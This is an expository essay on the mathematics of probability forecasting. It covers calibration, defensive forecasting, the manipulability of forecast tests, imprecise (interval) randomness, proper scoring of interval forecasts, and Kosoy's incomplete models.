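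Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's figures on pundits between 1985 and 2005, which show that neither optimists nor pessimists were calibrated. Optimists gave probabilities of 65 per cent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak ones that came true 12 per cent of the time.

To define calibration precisely, give each round $i$ a weight $w_i$ and take the weighted average of the forecast errors:

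$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(y_i-p_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Vovk and colleagues consider three kinds of weight. If every round has weight 1, an average near 0 means the forecasts are calibrated overall, i.e. the average forecast matches the frequency of 1s. To check calibration near a value $p^*$, they use a bump $I(p_i)$ centred on $p^*$, as in the tests behind K29. The average should then be near 0 for every $p^*$ that Forecaster has announced often enough. The weight $I(p_i,x_i)$ can also depend on the signal, for example by picking out forecasts near 0.7 on days when the barometer was falling.

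Suppose the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the signal is whether the round is odd or even. Four forecasters do as follows:

| Forecasts | Calibrated overall | Near each value | With the signal | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … (the last bit) | yes | no, off by 1 | no, off by 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 every time | yes | yes | no, off by 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, … | yes | no, off by 0.1 | no, off by 0.1 | 0.01 |
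| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

The last-bit rule passes the overall test but is wrong in every round. The forecaster who always announces 0.5 passes the test of calibration near each forecast value without having learned anything. The forecaster who announces 0.9 and 0.1 knows nearly everything about the sequence but fails that calibration test.

A test can miss a pattern in the outcomes if it groups rounds by the wrong signal. If the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1, 1, half of the odd rounds and half of the even rounds are 1s, so a constant forecast of 0.5 passes a test that checks odd and even rounds separately. The same forecast fails a test on the rounds that follow two 0s, because the outcome in those rounds is always 1.

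Calibration near each value is still useful to people who act on forecasts. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and getting wet without one means a loss of 0.9, so it is better to carry one when the chance of rain is above 0.1. If the forecasts are calibrated, anyone who follows this rule has an average loss equal to the one the forecasts imply, though a better forecaster could still reduce that loss.

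### A Reality that contradicts every forecast

Dawid's counterexample shows that no forecaster who announces a definite number each time can guarantee calibration near every value. Reality sees the forecast first, then plays 1 if the forecast is below $\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least $\tfrac12$. This strategy produces the alternating sequence in the table when played against the last-bit rule.

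Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and restate it as a bet. When the price $p$ is below $\tfrac12$, Skeptic buys $K/(1-p)$ tickets, where $K$ is Skeptic's current capital. When $p$ is $\tfrac12$ or more, Skeptic sells $K/p$ tickets. Skeptic can afford the bet and gains $K$ in both cases, so the capital doubles every round and is more than a million times its starting value after twenty rounds.

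Defensive forecasting doesn't protect Forecaster from this bet, because the stake jumps at $\tfrac12$. But Forecaster can still defend against continuous tests. With the kernel $1+pq$ and a first forecast of $\tfrac12$, the forecasts against Dawid's Reality begin

$$0.5,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0.4,\ 1,\ 0.05,\ 0.54,\ 0.23,\ 0.62,\ 0.27,\ \ldots$$

and by the sixteenth round they are swinging between about 0.3 and 0.6. They slowly close in on one half. A forecast of 0.3 always meets a 1, so the errors near 0.3 are all positive and Skeptic wants to buy there, which drives Forecaster away. Only around $\tfrac12$ are positive and negative errors close enough to cancel.

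A bound from the discussion of this kernel shows how fast the drift must be. On any data,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(1-2p_t)(y_t-p_t)\le\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}}.$$

Against Dawid's Reality, the two factors in each term never have opposite signs, and the second has absolute value at least $\tfrac12$. Each term is therefore at least $|p_t-\tfrac12|$, so the forecasts' average distance from $\tfrac12$ is also at most $\sqrt{10/T}$. This bound is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100,000.

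Once the forecasts crowd around one half, no continuous test can separate those just below it, which always precede a 1, from those just above it, which always precede a 0. If Skeptic replaces the stake's jump at one half with a steady fall from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to −1 at 0.51, Forecaster announces exactly 0.5, where the stake is zero. An observer who reads the forecasts to two decimal places eventually sees 0.50 every time, followed by a 1 about half the time.

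Whether the hidden failure matters depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who bets on a 1 whenever the forecast is at least $\tfrac12$ will lose every bet, but the failure does no harm to someone who treats 0.499 and 0.501 alike.

### Hiding the exact forecast

Dawid's Reality needs to know the exact forecast before choosing the outcome. In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who hides the exact forecast from Reality by randomising can be almost certain of achieving calibration on any sequence. To score calibration, they square the difference between each announced value and the frequency of 1s on the rounds when it was announced, then average the squares over all rounds.

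The proof in Foster and Vohra's survey restricts Forecaster to the values $0, 1/k, 2/k, \ldots, 1$. Suppose first that Reality must reveal its randomised strategy, but not the outcomes. Forecaster can then calculate the true probability of a 1 in each round and round it to the nearest permitted value, which gives a small expected score if there are enough rounds. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in a finite game of this kind does no worse by having to choose a randomised strategy first. Forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that keeps the expected score equally small without knowing Reality's strategy.

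Vovk and Shafer extend this from calibration to any betting strategy, continuous or not, whose stakes are bounded in each round. They add a player called Random Number Generator, who draws each forecast from a distribution that Forecaster chooses. Forecaster also bets against these draws, starting with a capital of 1. If $F_n$ is Forecaster's capital from those bets and $K_n$ is Skeptic's, Forecaster can ensure that

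$$K_n\le(1+\epsilon)F_n$$

for any chosen $\epsilon>0$. Skeptic can therefore become rich only if Forecaster also becomes rich, which would be evidence that the draws were not properly random.

The guarantee is useful only if Reality doesn't react to the draws. But the draws need not vary much, as in the earlier coin toss between 0.499 and 0.5. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster noticed this in 2004 for some calibration results, and Vovk later proved it more generally.

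### Passing without knowing anything

These results create a problem for anyone who uses tests to find good forecasters. If someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass any test disclosed in advance, passing such a test is no evidence that a forecaster knows about the weather. Economists call a test manipulable if an ignorant forecaster can pass it.

Sandroni (2003) proved a general version in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*. Suppose that Alice tests Bob's forecasts over a fixed number of rounds, that Bob knows the test, and that the test passes the true probabilities with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, whatever those probabilities are. Bob can then randomize his forecasts so that he passes with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the same minimax theorem as Vovk's proof of Levin's lemma.

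More data do not help Alice. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) lets her test run forever, provided that any rejection comes after finitely many rounds and depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. Bob can still pass with a probability as close to $1-\epsilon$ as he likes. The paper also shows that it does not help for Alice to pay for forecasts and fine Bob when the test rejects them. An ignorant Bob, even one who judges a contract by the worst possible data, will find any contract acceptable that a true expert would always accept. According to Foster and Vohra, Shmaya later removed the requirement that rejection come in finite time.

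Alice can do better if Bob has to give her a complete probability measure at the start. She can then use his predictions about situations that have not arisen, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, assign to each measure a set of sequences that has probability 1 under that measure but is small in a topological sense. Bob passes if the actual sequence is in the set for his measure. They prove that some test of this kind cannot be manipulated, meaning that however Bob randomises, he is certain to fail on uncountably many sequences.

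Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that does not need this assumption. Such tests are still hard to use. Foster and Vohra warn that an ignorant forecaster may go an extremely long time before failing. The tests also require a complete probability measure, so they cannot be used in the betting game, where Forecaster announces one price at a time and may not have such a measure.

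Another way to prevent manipulation is to restrict the theories that Bob may propose. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers theories whose unknown parameters an expert could learn from data. Bob must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A true expert passes the test, and an ignorant one cannot manipulate it.

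Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem still holds if every probability must lie in a given interval, but not if every probability must lie outside an interval around one half. Suppose Bob claims that the probability of a 1 is always below 0.4 or above 0.6. He then can't announce one half, as Forecaster did against Dawid's Reality. If the outcomes look like tosses of a fair coin, a Skeptic who buys tickets at Bob's low prices and sells them at his high ones gains at least 0.1 per ticket on average.

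Bob may also lack the computing power to pass a test. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the bits encode a number followed by its possible factors. The test rejects any forecaster who does not give high probability to correct factorisations when they appear. Checking the factors is quick, but an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring the numbers, and no efficient way to do that on ordinary computers is known. This weakens the general theorems, which prove that a strategy exists but not that it is practical to compute. The objection does not apply to K29, whose forecasts need only a binary search.

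### What a pass is still worth

The objection is right that passing a disclosed test is not evidence of knowledge. But a forecaster who passes demanding tests may still be worth listening to. Let $q_t$ be the forecasts of some rival rule. Expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_t(y_t-p_t)^2-\sum_t(y_t-q_t)^2=2\sum_t(y_t-p_t)(q_t-p_t)-\sum_t(q_t-p_t)^2 .$$

If Forecaster passes Skeptic's tests for correlation between its errors and $q_t$ and between its errors and $p_t$, the first sum on the right is small compared with the number of rounds. Forecaster's mean squared error is then at most slightly above the rival's.

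For the repeated bits, let $q_t$ be the free bit, which predicts its copy perfectly. A Forecaster who passes these two tests must also predict the copies with an error that tends to zero, whereas one who defends only against tests that ignore the free bits can pass by always announcing 0.5. The useful knowledge came from whoever thought to compare the copies with the free bits, and it entered the forecasts through the choice of test.

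Keeping the test secret does not help if Bob can guess how Alice will choose it, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test, and he can prepare for that. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any random method Bob uses, there are a sequence and a test on which he fails with probability as close to 1 as desired, even though the test passes a true expert at least half of the time. Similarly, in the betting game, defensive forecasting does not weaken a new Skeptic who has an idea that Forecaster never considered.

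Competition between forecasters can have the same effect. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the rounds where a rival made a particular forecast. On the alternating bits, the forecaster who always announces 0.5 fails on the rounds where the perfect forecaster announced 1. The ignorant forecaster cannot prepare for this without knowing the rival's method. It helps to have a real expert among the rivals, because if nobody knows the truth, all of them may be able to pass a comparison that Alice has disclosed.

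*Testable Forecasts* (2021) gives exact conditions under which a test can tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones. It also shows that the best tests compare a forecaster's likelihood with that of a hypothetical Bayesian observer.

*Betting interpretations of probability* (Shafer, 2010) distinguishes forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast from theories, such as quantum mechanics, that predict a long sequence in advance. When such a theory predicts successfully, we learn something about the world. Success with feedback has practical value but, in Shafer's words, "tells us nothing about phenomena".

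Feedback matters because without it Bob may be unable to guarantee a pass. Suppose he has to seal 1,000 forecasts in an envelope before the first outcome, and passes if their average is within 0.1 of the frequency of 1s. He needs an average of at least 0.9 if all the outcomes are 1, and at most 0.1 if they are all 0. No list of forecasts satisfies both conditions, so even if he randomises, his chance of passing is at most one half on at least one of these two sequences. With feedback, he could pass on every sequence by using each outcome as his next forecast.

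Shafer's conclusion is slightly too strong. Feedback guarantees calibration, but not confident forecasts with small errors. On tosses of a fair coin, every method has an expected mean squared error of at least 0.25. If a defensive forecaster's mean squared error is 0.01 over a long sequence, the data so far contained a pattern it could use. The low error doesn't show that the pattern will continue. Perdomo and Recht point out that the guarantees concern only the outcomes that occur, and that expecting the future to resemble the past is a separate assumption.

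Because a forecaster can make any sequence look random in any chosen respect, Vovk and Shafer see little content in the claim that data follow some completely unknown probability law. They suggest calling such forecasts "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future".

### Recent methods and the limits of calibration

Gopalan and Hu describe calibration by comparing two worlds. In the first, each forecast is paired with its actual outcome. In the second, it is paired with a simulated coin toss that comes up 1 with the forecast probability. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if the pairs have the same distribution in both worlds. Approximate calibration can be measured by how well the best test in a chosen, limited class distinguishes the two worlds.

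The most common measure, expected calibration error, allows every bounded test, including discontinuous ones. It averages the absolute difference between each forecast and the frequency of 1s after exactly that forecast. If Forecaster always announces 0.5 on alternating bits, this error is 0. If the forecasts change to 0.499 before each 1 and 0.501 before each 0, the error jumps to 0.501, as in Dawid's counterexample. Smooth calibration error avoids this jump by using only tests that change gradually with the forecast.

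Jumps also make calibration slower to achieve. Foster and Vohra's original method keeps the total expected calibration error over $T$ rounds to about $T^{2/3}$, and Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can reduce it to the order of $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, these rates correspond to average errors of 0.01 and 0.001 after a million rounds. The best possible rate was unknown as of 2025. Some newer measures of calibration do allow a total error of order $\sqrt T$.

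The difference in the number of rounds needed is larger when there are more than two outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that brings the error on its chosen tests down to $\epsilon$ in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. For classical calibration, the number of rounds must grow as a power of the number of outcomes, and the exponent rises as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

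Their algorithm also addresses the problem, left open by Vovk and colleagues, of finding defensive forecasts efficiently in many dimensions. It uses randomisation and controls the tests on average. For example, in a joint forecast of daily rainfall in all 50 US states, it can guarantee that the forecast averages and the correlations between states agree with the data on all tests in a chosen infinite class, with errors that shrink like $1/\sqrt T$.

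Yet each day's forecast distribution contains only 51 possible patterns of rainfall for the whole country, and the actual rainfall will almost certainly match none of them. A Skeptic allowed to bet on "none of these 51 patterns" would pay nothing for the ticket and win on the first day. The forecasts pass because the tests cover only averages and correlations.

In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) combine many simple prediction rules, each of which may be only slightly better than guessing. Their forecaster keeps its errors nearly uncorrelated with every rule and with its own forecasts. They do not aim for full calibration because it is unattainable at the rates they want. By the identity above, the forecaster's mean squared error is close to that of the best combination of the rules, as long as the weights are not too large.

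The method also guarantees that the forecaster's error falls towards zero if some simple rule beats guessing by a fixed margin under every reweighting of the rounds that doesn't concentrate the weight on too few of them. In experiments on four real data sets, the method matched or came close to the best of its competitors, most of which took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

Noarov and Roth consider a forecaster whose error stays high. They weight each round by the size of its error, $|y_t-p_t|$, and show that none of the simple rules does much better than guessing on the reweighted data.

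## When data call for an interval rather than a single number

In a 2010 talk, Shafer concluded from defensive forecasting that "non-additivity is not needed", because a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can always make good single-number forecasts. Probabilities are non-additive when the lower prices of an event and its opposite add up to less than 1, as they do for every interval forecast of positive width. De Cooman and De Bock argue instead that randomness itself is imprecise and that only intervals can describe some sequences. Both sides support their views with theorems about the same betting game.

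Shafer accepts non-additive numbers for isolated events, so the dispute is about long sequences with feedback. An earlier talk, *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment* (Shafer, 2008), gives an example of an isolated event. Joe, who is reliable with probability 0.3, says that Glenn paid for his coffee. If Joe is reliable, Glenn paid, and if not, Joe's word tells us nothing. Shafer therefore gives "paid" a degree of belief of 0.3 and "did not pay" a degree of 0, which leaves 0.7 uncommitted. Defensive forecasting cannot be applied here because there is no agreed series of similar cases.

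### Randomness at two prices

De Cooman and De Bock (2017), in *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise*, extended a definition of randomness that goes back to Ville's bets. A forecasting system is a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history. Here each forecast is an interval, so Skeptic can buy tickets on a 1 at the upper end and sell them at the lower end. A sequence is random for the system if

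$$\sup_n K_n<\infty\quad\text{for every computable betting strategy}$$

that starts with a capital of 1, uses only these prices and never goes into debt. In other words, no program for placing bets makes Skeptic's capital grow without limit on that sequence.

The definition has to restrict Skeptic's strategies, just as Wald had to restrict selection rules, because, for any sequence, some strategy bets on exactly the right bits. The later paper proves its main results for several classes of permitted strategies, so those results don't depend on the exact choice of class.

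Widening the intervals leaves Skeptic fewer bets, so a sequence that is random for one forecasting system is also random for any system with wider intervals. At the extreme, every sequence is random for the constant interval from 0 to 1.

If a sequence is random for a constant interval, the frequency of 1s need not converge, but it must eventually stay within that interval or arbitrarily close to it. The same bound holds on the rounds chosen by any computable selection rule that selects infinitely many rounds.

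A sequence that is random for two constant intervals is also random for their overlap. Suppose the intervals are 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8. Against the overlap, from 0.4 to 0.6, Skeptic can buy at 0.6, as against the first interval, or sell at 0.4, as against the second. Skeptic's capital is the product of the growth from purchases and the growth from sales. Neither can grow without limit, so their product cannot either. (For one of the permitted classes, the one behind Martin-Löf randomness, de Cooman and De Bock leave the question open.)

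Randomness can also be defined using improbable events instead of bets. A test is a program that lists a series of events whose upper probabilities shrink towards zero, and a sequence fails the test if it belongs to all of them. De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock prove in *Randomness and Imprecision* (2023) that this definition agrees with the betting one if the interval forecasts are computable and satisfy a further technical condition.

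### A probability that alternates

Suppose the probability of a 1 is 0.7 in odd rounds and 0.3 in even rounds, and take a sequence that is random for these alternating forecasts. De Cooman and De Bock prove that such a sequence is random for a constant interval exactly when the interval contains both 0.3 and 0.7.

An interval that contains both numbers is safe, because it only takes bets away from Skeptic. An interval from 0.3 to 0.6 is unsafe, because Skeptic can buy at 0.6 in odd rounds, with bets tuned to 0.7 as in the earlier example with 70 per cent 1s, and sit out the even rounds. A constant forecast of 0.5 does even worse, although it matches the overall frequency of 1s, because Skeptic can buy in odd rounds and sell in even rounds.

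This sequence needs an interval only if the forecast has to stay the same. A forecaster who knows the pattern can announce 0.7 and 0.3 in turn, and no computable strategy will beat those forecasts. The constant interval is simpler but less precise. It may still be worth using if the probability varies in a way that is hard to learn, because its range can be easier to estimate than its value in each round.

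The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on is perfectly predictable, but the only constant interval for which it is random is the one from 0 to 1, because a program can buy before every 1 and sell before every 0. The width of the narrowest constant interval therefore doesn't measure how unpredictable a sequence is.

There may also be no narrowest interval. In another example, the forecast after $n$ outcomes is

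$$p_n=\frac12+(-1)^n\sqrt{\frac{8}{n+33}}.$$

After 1,000 outcomes these forecasts alternate between about 0.59 and 0.41, and after a million between 0.503 and 0.497. A sequence that is random for them is also random for every constant interval with one half strictly inside it, but not for one half itself or for any interval that ends there. The frequency of 1s tends to one half under every computable selection rule, so the sequence passes von Mises's kind of test. Skeptic can still get infinitely rich by betting at a price of one half, because the forecasts approach one half so slowly.

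### Sequences that no computable point forecaster fits

In all these examples, some computable point forecaster fits the data. De Cooman and De Bock prove that for some other sequences, no program can replace the interval with single probabilities, even if they change over time. For any interval $I$, there is a sequence that is random for the constant forecast $I$, but not for any computable forecasting system whose intervals are all narrower than $I$ by at least some fixed amount. If $I$ has positive width, this rules out every computable point forecaster.

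They credit Vovk with the essential idea of the proof. Let $I$ be the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. We consider only point forecasters. There are countably many programs, so we can list the computable forecasters as $F_0,F_1,F_2,\ldots$ We assign every second round to $F_0$, every fourth to $F_1$, every eighth to $F_2$, and so on, so that each forecaster gets infinitely many rounds and no round belongs to more than one forecaster.

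In a round assigned to $F_m$, Reality works out what $F_m$ would forecast. If the forecast is 0.5 or less, Reality makes the probability of a 1 equal to 0.7. Otherwise, Reality makes it 0.3. In its own rounds, $F_m$ is therefore always wrong by at least 0.2. (The actual proof uses probabilities slightly inside the interval, and also deals with narrow interval forecasts, which cannot cover both ends of $I$.)

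A sequence that is random for the probabilities Reality chose is also random for $I$, because all of those probabilities lie in $I$. But a Skeptic who plays against $F_m$ can run the same program, see which way the forecast is wrong, and buy or sell accordingly in the assigned rounds, so the Skeptic's capital grows without limit.

Dawid's Reality used the same trick to choose the outcome, but here Reality chooses only a probability, within limits that Forecaster could truthfully have announced.

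A point forecaster who announced Reality's probabilities would fit the sequence, but no program can do this. To carry out the construction, a program would have to list exactly the programs that define forecasters, and no general method can tell whether a program always produces an answer. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (2022) proves the related result that a point forecasting system with exactly the same random sequences as a constant interval of positive width must be uncomputable and change over time.

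### Why the two results are compatible

The theorems look contradictory because each side describes its result as being about what forecasters can do against tests. The difference is in who has to commit first. Write $S$ for a betting strategy, $F$ for a point forecaster and $\omega$ for a sequence of outcomes. Defensive forecasting and the theorem about intervals then have these forms:

$$\forall S\;\exists F\;\forall\omega:\quad S\text{ gains nothing against }F\text{ on }\omega,$$

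$$\exists\omega\;\forall F\;\exists S:\quad S\text{ becomes infinitely rich against }F\text{ on }\omega.$$

In the first line, Skeptic discloses a continuous strategy $S$ in advance. In the second, $F$ and $S$ are computable, and Skeptic chooses $S$ after learning which program Forecaster uses.

For example, K29 is a program, so it is on the list, say as $F_{10}$. On the sequence built from that list, the strategy that K29 defends against still gains nothing, but a different strategy, which runs K29 and bets in the rounds assigned to it, gets rich. Requiring Skeptic's strategy to be continuous does not protect K29, because this Skeptic can predict K29's forecast from the history and fix the number of tickets before hearing the price. The stake is then a constant, and therefore continuous, function of the price.

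Forecaster could defend against the new strategy too, but this would require a new program, which would also be on the list and have its own strategy that beats it. Forecaster also can't defend against a mixture of all computable strategies, because no program can list all of them and nothing else. Levin's neutral measure passes a universal test on every sequence, but it isn't computable.

The claim in Shafer's 2010 slides that defensive forecasts can "pass all statistical tests" is too strong, at least if a program has to make the forecasts. The 2008 talk called the test that Forecaster defends against "quasi-universal" and claimed only that Forecaster can defeat all reasonable betting strategies. This weaker claim holds, because a forecaster can choose a rich collection of tests in advance and pass them all.

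The theorem about intervals is also a weaker objection to point forecasting than it sounds. If some computable point forecaster gives the true probabilities, a sequence of the kind in the theorem has probability zero. The failures can take a very long time to appear. In the simplified construction, $F_{10}$ is responsible for only one round in 2,048, so if it always announces 0.5, Skeptic needs about 115,000 rounds to multiply the capital by 100. No finite record can show that a sequence is of this kind, because for any finite record some program would have forecast every bit correctly.

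The practical case for intervals is therefore stronger where Forecaster lacks something that defensive forecasting needs, such as the chance to adjust the forecast after each outcome. Someone who has to issue a single forecast for a whole year has no such chance. If the probability will vary between 0.3 and 0.7 over the year, an interval is the only honest constant forecast. Shafer allows for this in his 2010 talk, where he says that predictions made without feedback may be non-additive.

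### Judging interval forecasts

Forecasters who may use intervals can avoid ever being wrong by always announcing 0 to 1. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, notes this problem for the following definition of calibration. Suppose that for each of $d$ events the forecast runs from $\underline p_i$ to $\overline p_i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The forecasts are imprecisely calibrated if

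$$\sum_{i=1}^d\underline p_i\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^d y_i\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^d\overline p_i .$$

If the forecast probability of rain is 0.2 to 0.4 on each of 100 days, for example, it must rain on at least 20 and at most 40 of them. An open-air theatre that loses £1,000 on every wet day can then expect to lose between £20,000 and £40,000, and a cautious manager can budget for the larger sum.

The definition applies to finite sets of events, and it is hard to meet when the set is small. A forecast of 0.4 to 0.6 for a single coin toss always fails, because the number of heads is 0 or 1. With a fair coin and the same forecast for each toss, the chance of passing is about 66 per cent for 10 tosses and 96 per cent for 100. Höltgen suggests turning point forecasts into intervals by adding a margin on each side that shrinks as the number of events grows.

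As with point forecasts, the result depends on which events go into the sum. On the alternating sequence, a constant forecast of 0.45 to 0.55 will probably pass across 1,000 rounds but fail badly on the odd rounds alone. For point forecasts, Höltgen requires calibration on each set of events that have the same stakes for the decision-maker. The same idea applies to intervals, so someone who bets only in odd rounds needs forecasts that are calibrated on those rounds.

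None of this penalises the interval from 0 to 1, but that interval is a special case. De Cooman and De Bock show that for any other constant interval, even 0 to 0.99, the random sequences form a meagre set, which is topologically small, just as they do for a point forecast. In a topologically typical sequence, the frequency of 1s swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1, and only the interval from 0 to 1 allows this.

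Judging interval forecasts fairly therefore means considering width as well as errors. Skeptic's capital can show that an interval is too narrow or in the wrong place, as with the 70 ones in 100 bits, but not that it is needlessly wide. The same issue arises in machine learning, where *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) tests whether credal sets built from several classifiers' predictions are calibrated.

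### Paying for an honest interval

For point forecasts, a scoring rule combines accuracy and sharpness in one number. Suppose a forecaster who announces $q$ loses $(q-y)^2$. If she believes the probability is $p$, her expected loss is

$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. A score is called proper if honesty is always at least as good as any other report, and strictly proper if it is better than all of them.

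In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) look for a score that rewards honest reporting when the forecaster believes a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. They first require an honest report to have at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the set, and a better one under at least one distribution. They prove that no score meets both conditions, and that a score that meets only the first must be the same for every forecast.

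The reason is easy to see for rain. Someone who believes only that the probability is between 0 and 1 must not regret saying so even if rain is certain, or if a dry day is certain. So the report "0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other report, whether or not it rains. But someone who believes exactly 0.6 must do at least as well by reporting 0.6 as by reporting "0 to 1". Both conditions can hold only if the two reports always earn the same score. (The argument leaves one small loophole, because the score may still penalise a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 that turns out to be wrong.)

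Singh and colleagues get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker tells the forecaster in advance how she will turn a credal set into a decision, for instance by averaging the expected payoffs or by looking at the worst one. The forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the decision-maker's payoff, and uses the announced rule to compare the reports he could make. Under that rule, he never does better by misreporting his beliefs.

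It may not gain him anything either. In the earlier example, the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 0.1. If the forecaster believes the chance is between 0.05 and 0.3 and reports that interval, a decision-maker who plans for the worst case will carry the umbrella. She would also carry it if he reported just 0.3, and he would be paid the same. Singh and colleagues prove that payments of this type cannot be strictly proper for any announced rule that respects unanimity, meaning a rule that ranks one action above another whenever that action is better under every distribution in the set.

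Their solution is to keep part of the rule secret. The decision-maker announces how she will draw the rule at random, but draws it only after receiving the report. Suppose she must choose a number $a$ and will lose $(a-y)^2$. She draws $t$ uniformly from 0 to 1 and chooses the number that lies a fraction $t$ of the way up the reported interval. A forecaster who believes the probability is between 0.2 and 0.6 applies the same $t$ to this interval, which gives a probability of $0.2+0.4t$. If he reports honestly, her choice always equals this number. If he reports only 0.4, the expected loss rises by the average of $(0.2-0.4t)^2$, about 0.013. Singh and colleagues conclude that such a score is strictly proper if every way of weighting the distributions has a chance of being drawn.

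This works only when different beliefs lead to different best actions, because the forecaster loses by a false report only if it changes what the decision-maker does. Singh and colleagues assume a finite list of actions, but no finite list has a different action for every probability. In the umbrella example, all intervals above 0.1 lead to the same action and the same payment, however the decision-maker draws the rule.

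The result also depends heavily on how the forecaster evaluates his own prospects. In the example with the number $a$, suppose the true probability is some fixed $p$. If he reports an interval with midpoint $m$ and width $w$, the average loss is

$$p(1-p)+(m-p)^2+\frac{w^2}{12}.$$

The last term penalises the interval from 0 to 1 by about 0.083, but it also penalises intervals that honestly express a forecaster's uncertainty. Whatever the true probability is, a forecaster who believes it lies between 0.2 and 0.6 can expect a loss about 0.013 smaller if he reports 0.4 alone. He prefers to report the full interval only if he lets the decision-maker's random draw settle which probability in his own set to use. A forecaster who compares the two reports under each probability he considers possible will always report the midpoint, so the decision-maker will never learn how unsure he was.

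## Kosoy's incomplete models

Forecasters in the earlier games could leave a question open by pricing fewer quantities or by announcing an interval. In Vanessa Kosoy's theory, Forecaster always announces a complete probability measure over everything still to come, and only the hypotheses are partial. The main result is that one forecaster can learn every correct hypothesis on a list, even if each describes only a small part of the world.

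An incomplete model is a convex set $M$ of probability measures on infinite sequences of observations $x_1,x_2,\ldots$ Kosoy gives three examples, and in each of them a single condition defines the members of $M$:

| Model | Condition on every member $\mu$ | A next-step forecast that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bits | $\mu(x_{2k}=x_{2k-1})=1$ for every $k$ | 0.8 for a 1, just after a free bit of 1 |
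| Odd numbers (from 0, 1, 2, 3) | $\mu(x_n\in\{1,3\})=1$ for every $n$ | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Noisy sensor (from 0, 1, 2) | each outcome has conditional probability at least 0.1 at every step | 0.04, 0.48, 0.48 |

### Conditioning a set on the past

After $n$ observations, Forecaster announces a measure $F_n$ on whole sequences that gives probability 1 to the observations so far. A Bayesian would get every $F_n$ by conditioning a single prior on those observations. Kosoy does not require this, so $F_{n+1}$ may differ from $F_n$ conditioned on the new observation, much as a market price can move without any news.

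To compare $F_n$ with a model, we also have to condition the model. If there are finitely many possible observations at each step and the history so far is $y$, the conditioned model is

$$M_n=\overline{\{\mu(\cdot\mid y):\ \mu\in M,\ \mu(y)>0\}},$$

where the bar means that the set also includes its limits. Each member that gave $y$ a positive probability updates in the ordinary way, and the others drop out.

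A member therefore stays in the set however badly it predicted the past, unless it gave the past probability zero. Let $M$ consist of a coin with probability 0.3 of a 1, a coin with probability 0.7, and all mixtures of the two. After 700 ones in 1,000 bits, a Bayesian who started with equal weights on the two coins would favour the 0.7 coin by odds of about $10^{147}$ to 1. But $M_n$ still contains the 0.3 coin, and the forecasts in $M_n$ for future bits are the same as those in $M$ at the start.

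When observations can take a continuous range of values, a particular history usually has probability zero and the formula fails. Kosoy then accepts any convex sets that vary suitably with the history and contain the conditional measures of every member of $M$, except on a set of histories with probability zero. Such a choice is called a regular upper bound because the sets may be larger than necessary. The set of all measures always qualifies, but convergence to it is uninformative.

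### A distance that keeps up with the data

Kosoy measures how far apart two probability measures are by their largest disagreement over the price of a gamble:

$$d(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{\|f\|\le1}\bigl(E_\mu[f]-E_\nu[f]\bigr).$$

The size $\|f\|$ is the gamble's largest absolute payoff plus its steepness. Steepness is the largest ratio of the change in payoff between two sequences to the distance between them. If sequences that first differ at position $m$ are $2^{1-m}$ apart, a gamble on a bit far along the sequence is very steep, because it pays differently on sequences that are very close together. Only a small stake on it is therefore allowed. The resulting distance is close to the Wasserstein, or earth mover's, distance.

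Convergence would be trivial with one fixed distance. After 20 bits, all the sequences that are still possible lie within $2^{-20}$ of one another, so any two forecasts that agree with the past are less than a millionth apart, even if they make opposite predictions about the next bit.

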